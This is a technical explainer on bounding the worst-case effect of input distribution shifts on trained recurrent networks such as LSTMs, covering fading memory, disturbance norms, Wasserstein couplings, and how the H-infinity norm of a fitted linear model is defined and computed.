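# Bounding the worst-case effect of input shifts on trained recurrent networks with the H-infinity norm

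## Why can a change in the inputs build up inside a recurrent network?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. At step t it takes the new input x_t, combines it with the previous state s_{t-1}, and computes the next state:

s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)

Training fixes the function f, which a recurrent network then applies at every step. A bad input changes the network's state as well as its output, and that state feeds into the next step, so the error carries over to later steps. A feedforward network carries no state along a sequence, so a bad input affects only one output.

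Most large language models today use transformers, a different design, but recurrent updates have come back in hybrid models such as OLMo Hybrid 7B and Granite 4.0 H-Small. *SPARE* (Wan, Zheng and Chen, 2026) compresses these models' recurrent memory to speed up text generation. Google's operational flood forecasting system uses a recurrent network (*Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space*, 2026), and control engineers use recurrent networks as learned models of machines (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, 2026).

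### The LSTM cell

The flood forecaster is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Its state consists of a cell state c_t, which is the longer memory, and a hidden state h_t, which feeds the prediction. *Data-Driven Reduced-Complexity Modeling of Fluid Flows* (2026) calls LSTMs a standard choice for forecasting complex dynamical systems.

Three gates control the state. Each gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the cell computes from the current input and the previous hidden state. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state stays. The input gate sets how much of a new candidate value, itself between −1 and 1, goes in. The output gate sets how much of the cell state shows up in the hidden state. In one line, with multiplication entry by entry:

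c_t = forget_t × c_{t-1} + input_t × candidate_t,  h_t = output_t × tanh(c_t)

(The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.)

The gates exist because plain recurrent networks are hard to train. The training signal tends to vanish or explode as it passes back through many steps. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep learning from a control vantage point* that LSTMs can ease this problem. A forget gate close to 1 carries a number across many steps almost unchanged, even if the number is wrong.

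### Errors that fade, persist or grow

Shrink the cell state to one number, hold the gates fixed, and what remains is a leaky memory:

s_t = a s_{t-1} + x_t

Here a is the fraction of the old state that survives each step. If we run this memory twice on the same inputs but add 1 to the second run's input at one step, the difference between the two states is the state deviation. It starts at 1 and is a^k after k more steps.

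| Fraction kept, a | One error of 1, ten steps later | Fifty steps later | The same error at every step, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 | no limit |

The last column shows the build-up. Suppose a sensor reads 1 too high at every step, and a = 0.9. The effect of each error fades, but the total deviation grows from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71 and approaches 1/(1 − a) = 10, ten times the size of a single error.

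Real models use settings in this range. The flood-forecasting LSTM in *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* starts training with a forget-gate bias of 3. If the gate receives no other input, it keeps about 95% of the cell state at each step. About half of an error would then remain after fourteen steps, or three and a half days at the model's six-hourly resolution, and an error repeated at every step would build up to about 21 times its size. These figures describe only the starting point, because training changes the gate.

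Unlike the leaky memory, an LSTM has gates that depend on the inputs, so a disturbed input changes both how much the memory leaks and how much is added to it. The hidden state also feeds back into the gates. A deviation can therefore shrink during one stretch of a sequence and grow during another.

If an LSTM's forget gate never goes above 0.99, no entry of the cell state that starts at zero can pass 100, because the candidate value never exceeds 1. But this limit doesn't make errors fade, because two runs can both stay under it and never converge. Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, warn that when LSTMs are used in control systems, a brief anomaly in the input may leave wrong values in the state and cause lasting prediction errors.

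The useful sense of stability here is that the effect of past inputs fades. If two copies of a stable system receive different inputs up to some step and identical inputs from then on, their states converge. Bainier, Chaillet and colleagues (2026), in *State-space fading memory*, give the example of two identical memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has flowed through them. If the memristors receive different currents for a while and then the same current, their voltages gradually converge. Stephen Boyd and Leon Chua formalized this property for control and signal processing in 1985, under the name fading memory.

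For LSTMs the usual formal version is incremental input-to-state stability. It requires that for any two runs, with states s_t and s'_t,

‖s_t − s'_t‖ ≤ β(‖s_0 − s'_0‖, t) + γ(largest input difference so far)

The double bars measure the length of a vector. The function β shrinks to zero over time, so the effect of a difference in the starting states dies out. γ is zero when the inputs are identical and grows with the difference between them. For the leaky memory with a = 0.9, β is the starting difference times 0.9 to the power t, and γ is ten times the largest input difference, the same factor of ten as in the table. Bainier and colleagues add a memory kernel to the second term, a weight that discounts each past input difference by its age. Without the kernel, the formula gives a large input difference from long ago the same weight as one from the last step.

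Making the network forget faster would limit this buildup, but the network would also forget useful inputs. *A mathematical framework for time-delay reservoir computing analysis* (2026) describes this conflict in systems that keep a fixed recurrent part and train only the readout. In these systems, β has to decay fast enough to clear out the starting state but slowly enough to keep recent inputs. Yoshihara and colleagues found the same conflict when they trained LSTMs to predict water levels in a pair of connected tanks. They added a training penalty on slow forgetting. As they made the penalty stricter, the network's output tended to return to normal sooner after an anomaly, but its ordinary predictions tended to get worse.

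### What counts as an input shift

An input shift is a difference between the inputs a network was trained on and those it receives in use. Some shifts are inherent to the task. For example, *AIFL* (2026), which presents an LSTM for daily river flow worldwide, notes that global forecasting models are trained on reanalysis data (reconstructions of past weather) but use weather forecasts as inputs in operation.

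A case study in *HydroTuring* (2026), a set of physics checks for river models, tested cruder shifts by running the released weights of a flood-forecasting LSTM on partly simulated inputs. The network failed every check that moved its inputs outside the training range. Switching the same weather from daily to hourly records changed the predicted total runoff by 73.8% of the rainfall. The network has no input for the length of a time step, so it treated each hourly rate as a daily depth.

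Statisticians classify shifts by how they affect the correct output. Let P(x) be the distribution of the inputs and P(y | x) the distribution of the correct output for a given input.

- Under covariate shift P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. A winter brings more rain than any in the training record, but a given amount of rain still produces the same river.
- Under concept drift P(y | x) changes. Someone builds a dam upstream, and the same rain now produces a different river.

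Papers define the types of shift differently. *CaDrift* (2026) follows a convention that counts covariate shift as "virtual" concept drift. *Drift Happens* (2026) treats covariate shift and concept drift as separate, and adds label shift, a change in how common each answer is. Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, consider only shifts that change the inputs, and call such a shift concept drift if P(y | x) also changes.

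Sensor replacement and recalibration are borderline cases. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists them as covariate shift, which seems doubtful for a rain gauge that starts to read 10% high. The river hasn't changed, but a recorded 11 millimetres now corresponds to 10 millimetres of rain, so the right forecast for that reading has changed.

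Because f takes only the inputs and the previous state, a change in the right answers alone does not affect the network's state. If the dam is built and the rainfall record stays the same, the state deviation is exactly zero, but the forecast is still wrong. A limit on the state deviation therefore covers only the effect of the changed inputs, not how far the right answers have moved.

### The size of a disturbance

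The shifted input at step t is x_t + d_t, where x_t is the original input and the sequence d_t is the disturbance. To bound the disturbance's effect, we first have to measure its size, and there are two common ways to reduce a whole sequence to one number.

The energy norm, or ℓ2 norm, of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The peak norm, or ℓ∞ norm, is its largest absolute value at any step. The four-step disturbance (3, 0, −4, 0) has an energy norm of √(9 + 16) = 5 and a peak norm of 4, while (4, 4, 4, 4) has an energy norm of 8 and the same peak norm. If a disturbance continues at the same size for more steps, its energy norm grows but its peak norm doesn't change.

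For a sequence of T steps with one input per step, the energy norm is at least the peak norm and at most √T times the peak norm. It reaches that upper end when every step sits at the peak, as in (4, 4, 4, 4), where √4 = 2 and 8 is twice 4. Over a hundred steps the two norms can differ by a factor of ten. (With several inputs per step the conventions vary. Yoshihara and colleagues, for instance, take the length of the input vector at each step and then the largest of those lengths.)

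A disturbance bound, an upper limit α on the size of the disturbance, can be a mild assumption or a very strong one, depending on the norm. If α = 1 in the peak norm, a sensor may be wrong by 1 at every step for a year. In the energy norm, the same limit allows an error of 1 at a single step, or of 0.1 at each of a hundred steps, and no error at any other step.

### Average case and worst case

If a coin toss sets each error in the earlier leaky memory (a = 0.9) to +1 or −1, the errors partly cancel, and the deviation settles at a typical size (root mean square) of about 2.3. If the errors are all +1 or all −1, the size of the deviation approaches 10. With a = 0.99, the two figures are about 7 and 100, so a longer memory widens the gap. The peak norm of the disturbance is 1 in all four cases.

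Calculating the average effect of a disturbance requires a probability distribution for it, while calculating the worst-case effect requires only a bound on the disturbance. Schoellig and colleagues make the same distinction in control theory, between disturbances that stay within a bounded set and those that follow a probability distribution.

The worst pattern in this example is a constant bias, which a badly calibrated sensor produces without an adversary. The common complaint that worst-case analysis guards against patterns nobody will ever meet is sometimes fair, but it doesn't apply here.

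There are two ways to estimate a worst case, proof and search. A proof covers every disturbance within the bound at once. For the leaky memory, one line is enough to prove that the deviation can never exceed 1 + a + a² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − a). A proof gives an upper limit, which may be well above the true worst case. A search runs the system on many disturbances and keeps the largest deviation. This gives a lower limit, since an untried disturbance may cause a larger deviation. Random search can fall far below the true worst case. Among all sequences of twenty signs, only two produce the largest final deviation, so a random guess has one chance in 524,288 of hitting either. Yoshihara and colleagues treat the two methods as complements, because tests on data give only sparse guarantees for nonlinear models like LSTMs, while theory gives guarantees that are "limited but exhaustive"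 within their scope.

The one-line proof worked because a was a single fixed number. An LSTM has hundreds of state values, and its gates change at every step. Termehchi and colleagues get around this by analysing a simpler system in the network's place. Their chain of reasoning is:

shift → disturbance → linear model → norm → bound

They write the input shift as a disturbance d_t whose energy norm is at most α. They run the trained network, record its states, and fit matrices A and B so that s_t is approximately A s_{t-1} + B x_t. This linear model is a leaky memory that holds many numbers instead of one. From A and B they compute the H-infinity norm, which is the largest factor by which the model can amplify the energy norm of a disturbance. That factor times α is the bound on the energy norm of the state deviation.

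## Which input shifts can be described as a bounded disturbance?

Suppose an old rain gauge and its replacement stand side by side for a month. The old reading is x_t, the new one is x̂_t, and the disturbance is the difference, d_t = x̂_t − x_t. So x̂ = x + d by definition, whatever is wrong with the new gauge. The two sequences only need to have the same length and the same input variables.

Most shifts don't come with such pairs. If a network trained on one river basin receives inputs from another, no day in the second basin is the shifted version of a particular day in the first. We have only two probability distributions over sequences, so we must pair the sequences ourselves to define a disturbance. We can do this with a coupling, which is a joint distribution over pairs (x, x̂) in which x on its own follows the original distribution and x̂ on its own follows the shifted one. A coupling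 always exists, because we can draw the two sequences independently. Every shift between sequences of the same format therefore has at least one disturbance, and usually has many of very different sizes.

Suppose a single input is 0 or 10 with equal probability before the shift, and 1 or 11 with equal probability after it. If we pair 0 with 1 and 10 with 11, d is always 1. If we pair 0 with 11 and 10 with 1, d is 11 when x is 0 and −9 when x is 10. Sometimes d depends on x under every coupling. For example, if a sensor gets stuck at 5, the only possible disturbance is d = 5 − x.

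### The independence assumption

Termehchi and colleagues assume that d_t is independent of x_t at every step. They write the shifted distribution as the convolution of the original distribution and the distribution of d, which is what results from drawing one sequence from each and adding them. (Strictly, this needs the whole disturbance sequence to be independent of the whole input sequence.)

The variances of independent quantities add up:

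Var(x̂_t) = Var(x_t) + Var(d_t)

A convolution therefore cannot narrow the spread of the inputs. This rules out the stuck sensor, a move to a building with steadier electricity use, and a weather forecast averaged over many simulations, which is smoother than real weather. Some shifts that widen the spread are ruled out too. Suppose a fault turns an input of 0 or 10 into 0 or 11. An independent d would have to make both 0 + d and 10 + d equal to 0 or 11, and no value of d does this.

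The bound on the state doesn't need the assumption, though. In the linear model, the shifted run follows ŝ_t = A ŝ_{t-1} + B(x_t + d_t). Subtracting the original run gives the state deviation δ_t = ŝ_t − s_t:

δ_t = A δ_{t-1} + B d_t

In a linear model, unlike a nonlinear one, the original input cancels out, so it makes no difference whether d is random noise, a function of x or the work of an attacker. Termehchi and colleagues prove their theorem about the state using only the size limit, a stable model and equal starting states. They could drop the independence assumption, and the theorem would then cover far more shifts.

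### From a size limit to a distance between distributions

Termehchi and colleagues also interpret their limit α as a limit on how far the input distribution has moved. The measure they use is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average distance between paired sequences that any coupling can achieve:

W₁(P, P̂) = the minimum over all couplings of E‖x̂ − x‖

Here E stands for the average, and the double bars for the energy norm of the difference between two sequences. In the earlier example with 0 or 10 and 1 or 11, the average distance is 1 for the first pairing and 10 for the second, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is 1.

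If every disturbance d has an energy norm of at most α, then the Wasserstein distance W₁ between the original and shifted input distributions is also at most α. This is because pairing each x with its own x + d gives a coupling whose average distance is at most α, and W₁ is the minimum average distance over all couplings.

The converse fails, because the average shift can be small even when a few sequences move far. If a shift leaves 99 sequences in 100 untouched and moves the last by 100α, the Wasserstein-1 distance (W₁) is still at most α. *Capture, Propagate, and Control Distributional Uncertainty* (Aolaritei, Lanzetti and Dörfler, 2023) gives a similar example with squared distances, where moving one point in a hundred by 10, one in ten thousand by 100, or one in a million by 1,000 gives the same average. So using the W₁ measured between two datasets as α does not give a valid limit for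 each sequence.

They do get a limit on the average. Let γ be the H-infinity norm of the linear model. For each pair, the energy norm of the state deviation is at most γ times that of the disturbance. Averaging over the best coupling gives

E‖δ‖ ≤ γ W₁(P, P̂)

Markov's inequality then implies that at most a tenth of the pairs can deviate by more than ten times this limit. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) proves a counterpart for linear control systems. If the disturbance distribution moves by at most ρ in Wasserstein-1 distance, the expected loss rises by at most ρ times the largest factor by which the controlled system can amplify a disturbance sequence.

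A limit for every sequence requires the Wasserstein-∞ distance, which replaces the average distance in a coupling with the largest. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) states that this distance is at most ε exactly when some coupling moves every point by at most ε. The state bound needs this condition with ε = α. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) and *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) prove related results for classifiers and loss functions: the worst distribution within a Wasserstein-∞ distance of ε produces the same expected loss as an adversary who may move each input by up to ε. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) shows that an adversary limited to ε in Wasserstein-1 distance is more powerful, because it can move a few inputs by more than ε if the average stays within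 ε.

When the pairs come from a coupling rather than from two instruments, the bound guarantees less. For the two river basins, it guarantees only that each sequence from the new basin puts the linear model in states close to those produced by some sequence from the old basin, not that the forecast for the new basin is good.

### Which shifts fit

The table below applies common shifts to a test signal, a sine wave with amplitude 1 and a 24-hour period. The signal has 96 hourly readings, the same length as the input window of the electricity forecaster that Termehchi and colleagues study. The unshifted signal has an energy norm of 6.9.

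| Shift | Disturbance d_t | Computed from x? | Energy norm over 96 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian sensor noise, standard deviation 0.1 | a new random number at each step | no | about 0.98 |
| Constant offset of 1 | 1 | no | 9.8 |
| Readings 10% too high | 0.1 x_t | yes | 0.69 |
| Readings one hour late | x_{t-1} − x_t | yes | 1.8 |
| Readings six hours late | x_{t-6} − x_t | yes | 9.8 |
| Four readings in a row replaced by 0 | −x_t at those steps | yes | up to 1.9 |
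| Adversary who may change each reading by 0.1 | the adversary's choice | usually | up to 0.98 |
| Change in the right answers only | 0 | – | 0 |

**Sensor noise** fits the independence assumption best, but Gaussian noise has no largest value, so no finite α covers it with certainty. In the table's example, an α of 1.21 would cover about 999 windows in 1,000.

**A constant offset** is also independent of x, but its energy norm grows with its duration. With hourly readings, an offset of 1 has an energy norm of √96 ≈ 9.8 over four days and √8,760 ≈ 94 over a year. For a standard control problem, *The Distributionally Robust Infinite-Horizon LQR* (2024) accounts for this growth by letting the permitted distance increase with the square root of the number of steps.

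**A change of scale** produces a disturbance proportional to the input, so a fixed α covers it only if the inputs are bounded. If the inputs shrink, their variance falls, so the shift can't be a convolution, but a fixed α still covers the disturbance under the same condition.

**A time delay** can be a very large disturbance, even though it looks harmless on a chart. If a unit sine is delayed by a quarter of its period, the difference between the original and delayed signals has an amplitude of √2 and a root mean square (RMS) of 1. Replacing the signal with zeros would be a smaller disturbance, because the difference would then be the signal itself, which has an RMS of only 0.71.

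The measured size of the delay also depends on how the windows are paired. If the windows start at random times of day, the delayed windows have exactly the same distribution as the originals, so every Wasserstein distance between the two is zero. Yet a forecaster that receives its data six hours late is in the wrong state for the present moment. For faults like this, it is more useful to compare each input with what the network should have received at the same time, since the best coupling pairs identical windows and removes the difference.

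**Missing data** affects the input differently depending on how the gaps are repaired. Suppose a building uses 50 kilowatts and four hourly readings are missing. Filling them with zeros gives a disturbance with an energy norm of 100. If the load is rising by 1 kilowatt an hour, repeating the last reading gives errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4, with an energy norm of 5.5. If the software deletes the missing steps instead, the sequences no longer have the same length, and every later reading arrives early. The switch from daily to hourly records in *HydroTuring* creates the same problem on a larger scale. Each daily value corresponds to 24 hourly values, so x̂ − x is undefined until someone decides how to align them.

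**An adversarial perturbation** fits the size limit because researchers normally define the attack by a limit on its size. That limit is often in the peak norm, and multiplying it by √T gives a limit on energy.

When **concept drift** leaves the inputs unchanged, as with the new dam upstream, the disturbance is zero. Termehchi and colleagues therefore add a separate constant, β, for changes in the right answers.

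One proposed test for telling covariate shift from concept drift compares the correlation between inputs and outputs before and after the shift. A stable correlation is taken as a sign of covariate shift, and a sharp drop as a sign of concept drift. This test can miss concept drift, and it can also report concept drift when there is none. If a dam halves every flow, the correlation between rain and flow stays the same, even though the correct output for every input has changed. Now suppose the output is the input plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the standard deviation of the input falls from 1 to 0.15, the correlation drops from 0.96 to 0.45, even though the relation between input and output hasn't changed.

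### Wasserstein distances in robust control

Control engineers use the same distances to design controllers when they only partly know the distribution of the disturbances. They start from a reference distribution, usually built from recorded samples, and consider every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of it. This set is called a Wasserstein ball, and the chosen distance is its radius. They then look for a controller whose expected cost stays low even for the worst distribution in the ball.

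*Distributionally robust infinite-horizon control* (Brouillon, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains that with a radius of zero, the designer trusts the samples completely and gets ordinary average-case control. If the radius is very large and disturbances are confined to a bounded region, the ball includes a distribution that always produces the worst disturbance, and the problem becomes a generalized form of H-infinity control. *Distributional robustness in minimax linear quadratic control with Wasserstein distance* (2021) presents a Wasserstein-based method that leads to the same controller as the H-infinity method.

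The bound of Termehchi and colleagues is at the cautious extreme because it uses only the size of the disturbance. In the table, the sensor noise and the adversary have about the same energy norm, so they get about the same bound, although the noise is very unlikely to take the most damaging form. Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025), in *L1-DRAC*, object that bounded-disturbance analysis ignores statistical information and gives overly conservative results. Their controller guarantees in advance that the true distribution of the state stays within a Wasserstein ball. A forecasting network has no controller to keep its state distribution within such a ball.

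A single gain also does not account for direction. Aolaritei and colleagues give the example of a linear map that removes every direction but one, where a bound based on the map's largest gain still allows for uncertainty in all directions. They instead propagate the ball itself through the linear system, which changes its shape, and the result is exact under a condition on the matrix. Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti (2025), in *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise*, do something similar for nonlinear systems where noise is added to the state after the nonlinear step, whereas in an LSTM the disturbance enters through the gates.

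### Choosing α before deployment

In their experiments, Termehchi and colleagues set a peak limit as a multiple of the data's standard deviation and multiply it by √T to get a limit on energy. This is a sensible way to see how the bound behaves for small and large shifts, but an operator can't use it to determine which multiple to expect.

The best evidence for a bound is a record of real input pairs. For the river-flow model in *AIFL*, reconstructed and forecast weather exist for the same dates, so an operator can compute the energy norm of their difference for each past window. If past and future windows are statistically interchangeable, the chance that the next window's norm exceeds the largest of 99 past norms is at most 1%. Collecting 99 separate four-day windows takes 396 days of records. Brouillon and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with extra sensors, or detailed simulators,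 as other sources of disturbance samples. They also warn that no guarantee is possible if the samples don't represent the long-run behaviour.

Where no pairs exist, statistical theory offers a way to set a Wasserstein radius. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) chooses the radius so that the ball around the recorded samples contains the true disturbance distribution with a prescribed confidence. This is impractical for long sequences because it requires too many samples. Martin and Belgioioso (2026) show in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* that the number of samples their guarantee requires grows as the radius to the power −d, where d is the number of values in a whole disturbance sequence. They call the number "prohibitively large" in their own example, which has 14 values. Halving the radius in that example requires about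 16,000 times as many samples. With 96 values, the factor is 2⁹⁶, about 8 × 10²⁸.

These requirements are probably too pessimistic. In Martin and Belgioioso's simulations, their limit on the controller's extra cost often held even when the true distribution lay outside the ball. For disturbances that are independent from step to step, Aolaritei and colleagues can estimate the distribution for one step and multiply the radius by the number of steps. With one input, a hundred times as many samples then cuts the radius by a factor of ten, compared with about 5% when working with whole 96-step sequences. But a miscalibrated sensor makes the same error at every step, so this method doesn't apply to one of the most damaging cases.

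A more basic problem is that a radius of this kind covers only sampling error, the gap between a set of samples and the distribution they came from, and not a later move to a different distribution. No amount of training data can show how far a sensor will drift in the future. Herceg and Antunes do allow for such a move, but in their example they simply set the radius to 0.08 and test a shift chosen to stay inside it.

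Choosing a very large α to be safe loosens the guarantee, because the bound on the state deviation grows in proportion to α. In control, Martin and Belgioioso find that their upper bound on the extra control cost grows at most linearly with the radius when the radius is small, and at most quadratically when it is large. With only 50 or 100 samples, though, a small positive radius gave better controllers than a radius near zero.

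*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the radius sets the degree of pessimism, while the underlying distance determines which changes count as small. In the table, a one-hour delay is more than twice as large in the energy norm as a 10% scale error, which may or may not match the harm each causes. For a network with several inputs, the norm also adds squared millimetres of rain to squared degrees of temperature unless someone rescales them first.

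An operator who can't estimate α can instead calculate its largest acceptable value from the largest acceptable state deviation. If the linear model's H-infinity norm is 10 and the application tolerates a deviation with an energy norm of 5, α can be at most 0.5. Over 96 steps, that allows a constant offset of up to 0.05. The operator can then ask the sensor's maker or run a calibration test to find out whether the sensor stays within that limit.

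## What does the H-infinity norm measure, and how is it computed?

In the linear model, the state deviation starts at zero and follows

δ_t = A δ_{t-1} + B d_t

The H-infinity norm, γ, is the largest possible ratio of the energy norm of δ to that of d. It covers sequences of every length, so testing disturbances one by one can't determine it.

Sine waves make the problem manageable. If d is a sine wave, a stable linear model settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, and only its height and timing change. It is therefore enough to find how strongly the model amplifies each frequency, and γ is the highest of these values. (A nonlinear network doesn't treat frequencies separately, so it needs a different measure, the incremental gain.)

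### From the recursion to a frequency response

Take a complex number z, multiply the equation for step t by z^{-t}, and add up the equations for all steps. Write d(z) for the sum of d_t z^{-t} and δ(z) for the sum of δ_t z^{-t}. Delaying a sequence by one step multiplies its sum by z^{-1}, so the recursion becomes

δ(z) = z^{-1} A δ(z) + B d(z)

Solving for δ(z) gives

δ(z) = G(z) d(z),  with G(z) = (I − z^{-1}A)^{-1} B

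where I is the identity matrix. G is the transfer function from the disturbance to the state deviation. Termehchi and colleagues write it as (zI − A)^{-1}B, which describes the same response shifted by one step. To follow only part of the state, they multiply G from the left by a matrix C that picks out the hidden state of the network's last layer.

To find the response to a wave that advances by an angle ω at each step, set z = e^{iω}, a complex number of length 1. At ω = 0 the wave is a constant offset, and at ω = π it changes sign at every step, which is the fastest a sampled wave can go. At each frequency G(ω) is a matrix, with a column for each input and a row for each state value. Its largest singular value, σ_max, is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. When the network has a single input, as the electricity forecaster does, G(ω) is one column and σ_max is the length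 of that column. The norm is the peak over all frequencies:

γ = max over ω from 0 to π of σ_max(G(ω))

### Why the peak equals the energy gain

Parseval's theorem states that a sequence has the same energy whether we add it up over time or over frequency:

Σ ‖d_t‖² = (1/2π) ∫ ‖d(ω)‖² dω

The integral runs from −π to π. If the model is stable, a disturbance of finite energy causes a deviation of finite energy, so the theorem applies to δ as well:

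Σ ‖δ_t‖² = (1/2π) ∫ ‖G(ω) d(ω)‖² dω ≤ γ² (1/2π) ∫ ‖d(ω)‖² dω = γ² Σ ‖d_t‖²

The inequality holds because G(ω) multiplies the length of any vector by at most γ at every frequency. Taking square roots of both sides shows that the energy norm of the deviation is at most γ times that of the disturbance.

No number smaller than γ bounds the ratio for every input. A long sine-wave burst at the frequency where σ_max peaks, with the inputs combined in the proportions that G amplifies most, brings the ratio close to γ. As the burst gets longer, its energy concentrates around that frequency and the ratio approaches γ.

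The gain for a short burst can be somewhat less than γ, so the norm slightly overestimates the worst case for a fixed window. The bound still holds for windows of any length, because cutting off later steps cannot add energy to the deviation.

The norm comes from robust control, the branch of control engineering that deals with disturbances and modelling errors when only their size is known. The H stands for Hardy space, a family of functions that includes stable transfer functions. Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings (2025), in *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems*, credit George Zames with popularizing the problem of choosing a controller that minimizes this norm. Zames worked in the frequency domain, which made the problem hard to solve. In 1989 John Doyle, Keith Glover, Pramod Khargonekar and Bruce Francis published *State-space solutions to standard H2 and H∞ control problems*, which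 reduced the search for a controller that keeps the norm below γ to solving two matrix equations and checking their solutions.

### A leaky memory and a resonant one

Take a model with one state value, A = 0.9 and B = 0.1. This is the leaky memory from before, with its input scaled down by ten. Its amplification at frequency ω is

|G(ω)| = 0.1 / √(1.81 − 1.8 cos ω)

A constant offset has cos ω = 1, so the model passes it on at full size, with a gain of 0.1/0.1 = 1. If each step is an hour, the model reduces an error with a daily cycle to 0.37 of its size and an error that changes sign every hour to 0.05. The worst disturbance is therefore a constant one, and γ = 1. If the constant offset lasts for 96 steps, the energy norm of the deviation over those steps is 0.93 times that of the disturbance, because the deviation takes time to build up. Over 1,000 steps, the ratio is 0.993.

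Constant offsets are not always the worst. Consider a state value p that depends on its own last two values:

p_t = 1.667 p_{t-1} − 0.9025 p_{t-2} + d_t

As a linear model, this has two state values, p_t and p_{t-1}. The eigenvalues of A, also called the poles of the system, are two complex numbers with magnitude 0.95 and angles of 0.5 and −0.5 radians. After a single push, p oscillates about once every 12.6 steps, and the swings shrink by 5% per step.

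A constant offset of 1 moves p by 4.3. A sine wave of height 1 that repeats every 12.6 steps moves it by 21, because the wave is in time with the system's natural oscillation. An error that changes sign at every step moves it by only 0.28. Testing this system with constant offsets alone would underestimate its gain by a factor of about five.

### Stability comes first

If A = 1.1 and B is still 0.1, the formula gives 0.1/|1 − 1.1| = 1 at ω = 0 and less at every other frequency, so the peak is 1, the same as for A = 0.9. But the state now grows by 10% a step. A single disturbance of 1 produces a deviation of 0.1 at first and about 1,400 a hundred steps later, and the deviation's energy grows without limit.

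The formula fails because it no longer describes the recursion. For A = 1.1, the only convergent expansion of G(ω) is in powers of 1/1.1 applied to future disturbances, so G(ω) is the frequency response of a different system, one that reacts to inputs before they arrive. The real deviation has infinite energy, so Parseval's theorem doesn't apply to it.

Software can return this meaningless number without warning. *dnorminf*, a MATLAB routine by Gahinet and Laub (1993), returns a finite peak unless an eigenvalue of A has length exactly 1. Its documentation notes that the peak is a gain only when the system is stable. To check stability, one can compute the eigenvalues of A and confirm that each has length below 1.

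Termehchi and colleagues assume stability, which they call reasonable because a well-trained LSTM should behave stably on the sequences it normally receives. But the norm depends on the matrix fitted to the network, and a least-squares fit can be unstable even when the system behind the data is stable. Dahdah and Forbes (2021), in *System Norm Regularization Methods for Koopman Operator Approximation*, fitted linear models to recordings of a soft robot arm, using powers and products of the measurements as extra state values. Two standard fitting methods produced unstable models whose predictions still stayed finite in all four test recordings, so the eigenvalues need to be checked even when a model's predictions are decent.

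Eigenvalues just inside the unit circle also cause problems. When Dahdah and Forbes modelled a beam in an aircraft fatigue test, they limited the eigenvalues to a magnitude of 1.00 in one fit and 0.99 in another. Both models were formally stable, but rounding errors made the first model's predictions diverge. The norm is also very sensitive to small changes in A near the unit circle. With B = 0.1, a model with one state value has a norm of 10 when A = 0.99 and 100 when A = 0.999, so an error of 0.009 in the fitted A changes the norm tenfold. LSTMs with a long memory are likely to produce such eigenvalues.

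The robot arm also shows that prediction accuracy is a poor guide to the norm. The ordinary fit had a very high gain, with a resonant peak at a high frequency. When Dahdah and Forbes added a penalty on the H-infinity norm to the fit, the gain fell at every frequency and the average prediction error stayed about the same. A γ computed from the ordinary fit would have mostly reflected an artefact of the fitting. Their models had many extra state values, which makes such artefacts more likely than in a model that uses the network's state alone, but a high peak from any fit deserves some suspicion.

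### Computing the peak

The obvious method is to evaluate σ_max on a grid of many frequencies and keep the largest value. This works for the leaky memory because its peak is at ω = 0, which any sensible grid includes.

A resonant peak can fall between the grid points. For the example above, ten evenly spaced frequencies from 0 to π give a maximum of 8.0, while the true peak is 21.4. If the poles have length 0.999 instead of 0.95, the peak is about 1,040, and a grid of a hundred frequencies gives only 133. A grid can underestimate the norm but never overestimate it, so the result may not be a valid upper bound. Termehchi and colleagues' model of the electricity forecaster has 512 state values, and each pair of complex eigenvalues close to the unit circle can add another narrow peak.

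Boyd, Balakrishnan and Kabamba (1988), in *On Computing the H_infinity-norm of a Transfer Matrix*, introduced a bisection method that avoids the problem. It starts with a guess for γ and tests whether the amplification equals that guess at any frequency. For the leaky memory we can do this by hand. Setting |G(ω)| equal to a guess g and rearranging gives

cos ω = (1.81 − 0.01/g²) / 1.8

With g = 2 the right-hand side is 1.004. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the curve never crosses 2, and since it is far below 2 at ω = π, it lies below 2 everywhere. With g = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0.983, so the curve reaches 0.5, at ω = 0.18. The norm therefore lies between 0.5 and 2. The curve never reaches the midpoint, 1.25, but it reaches the next midpoint, 0.875, so the norm lies between 0.875 and 1.25. Twenty such tests shrink the range to about a millionth of its original width.

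For a matrix model, an eigenvalue calculation replaces the cosine. Frazzoli (2011) derives the test for continuous-time systems in *Lecture 12* of an MIT control course. The test uses a matrix built from A, B, C and the guess, with twice as many rows as the model has states. The norm of a stable system is below the guess exactly when this matrix has no purely imaginary eigenvalue. In discrete time, the unit circle replaces the imaginary axis. One calculation covers all frequencies, including those between grid points, so Boyd and colleagues could guarantee the accuracy of the result. They also found bisection far more efficient than a search over frequencies.

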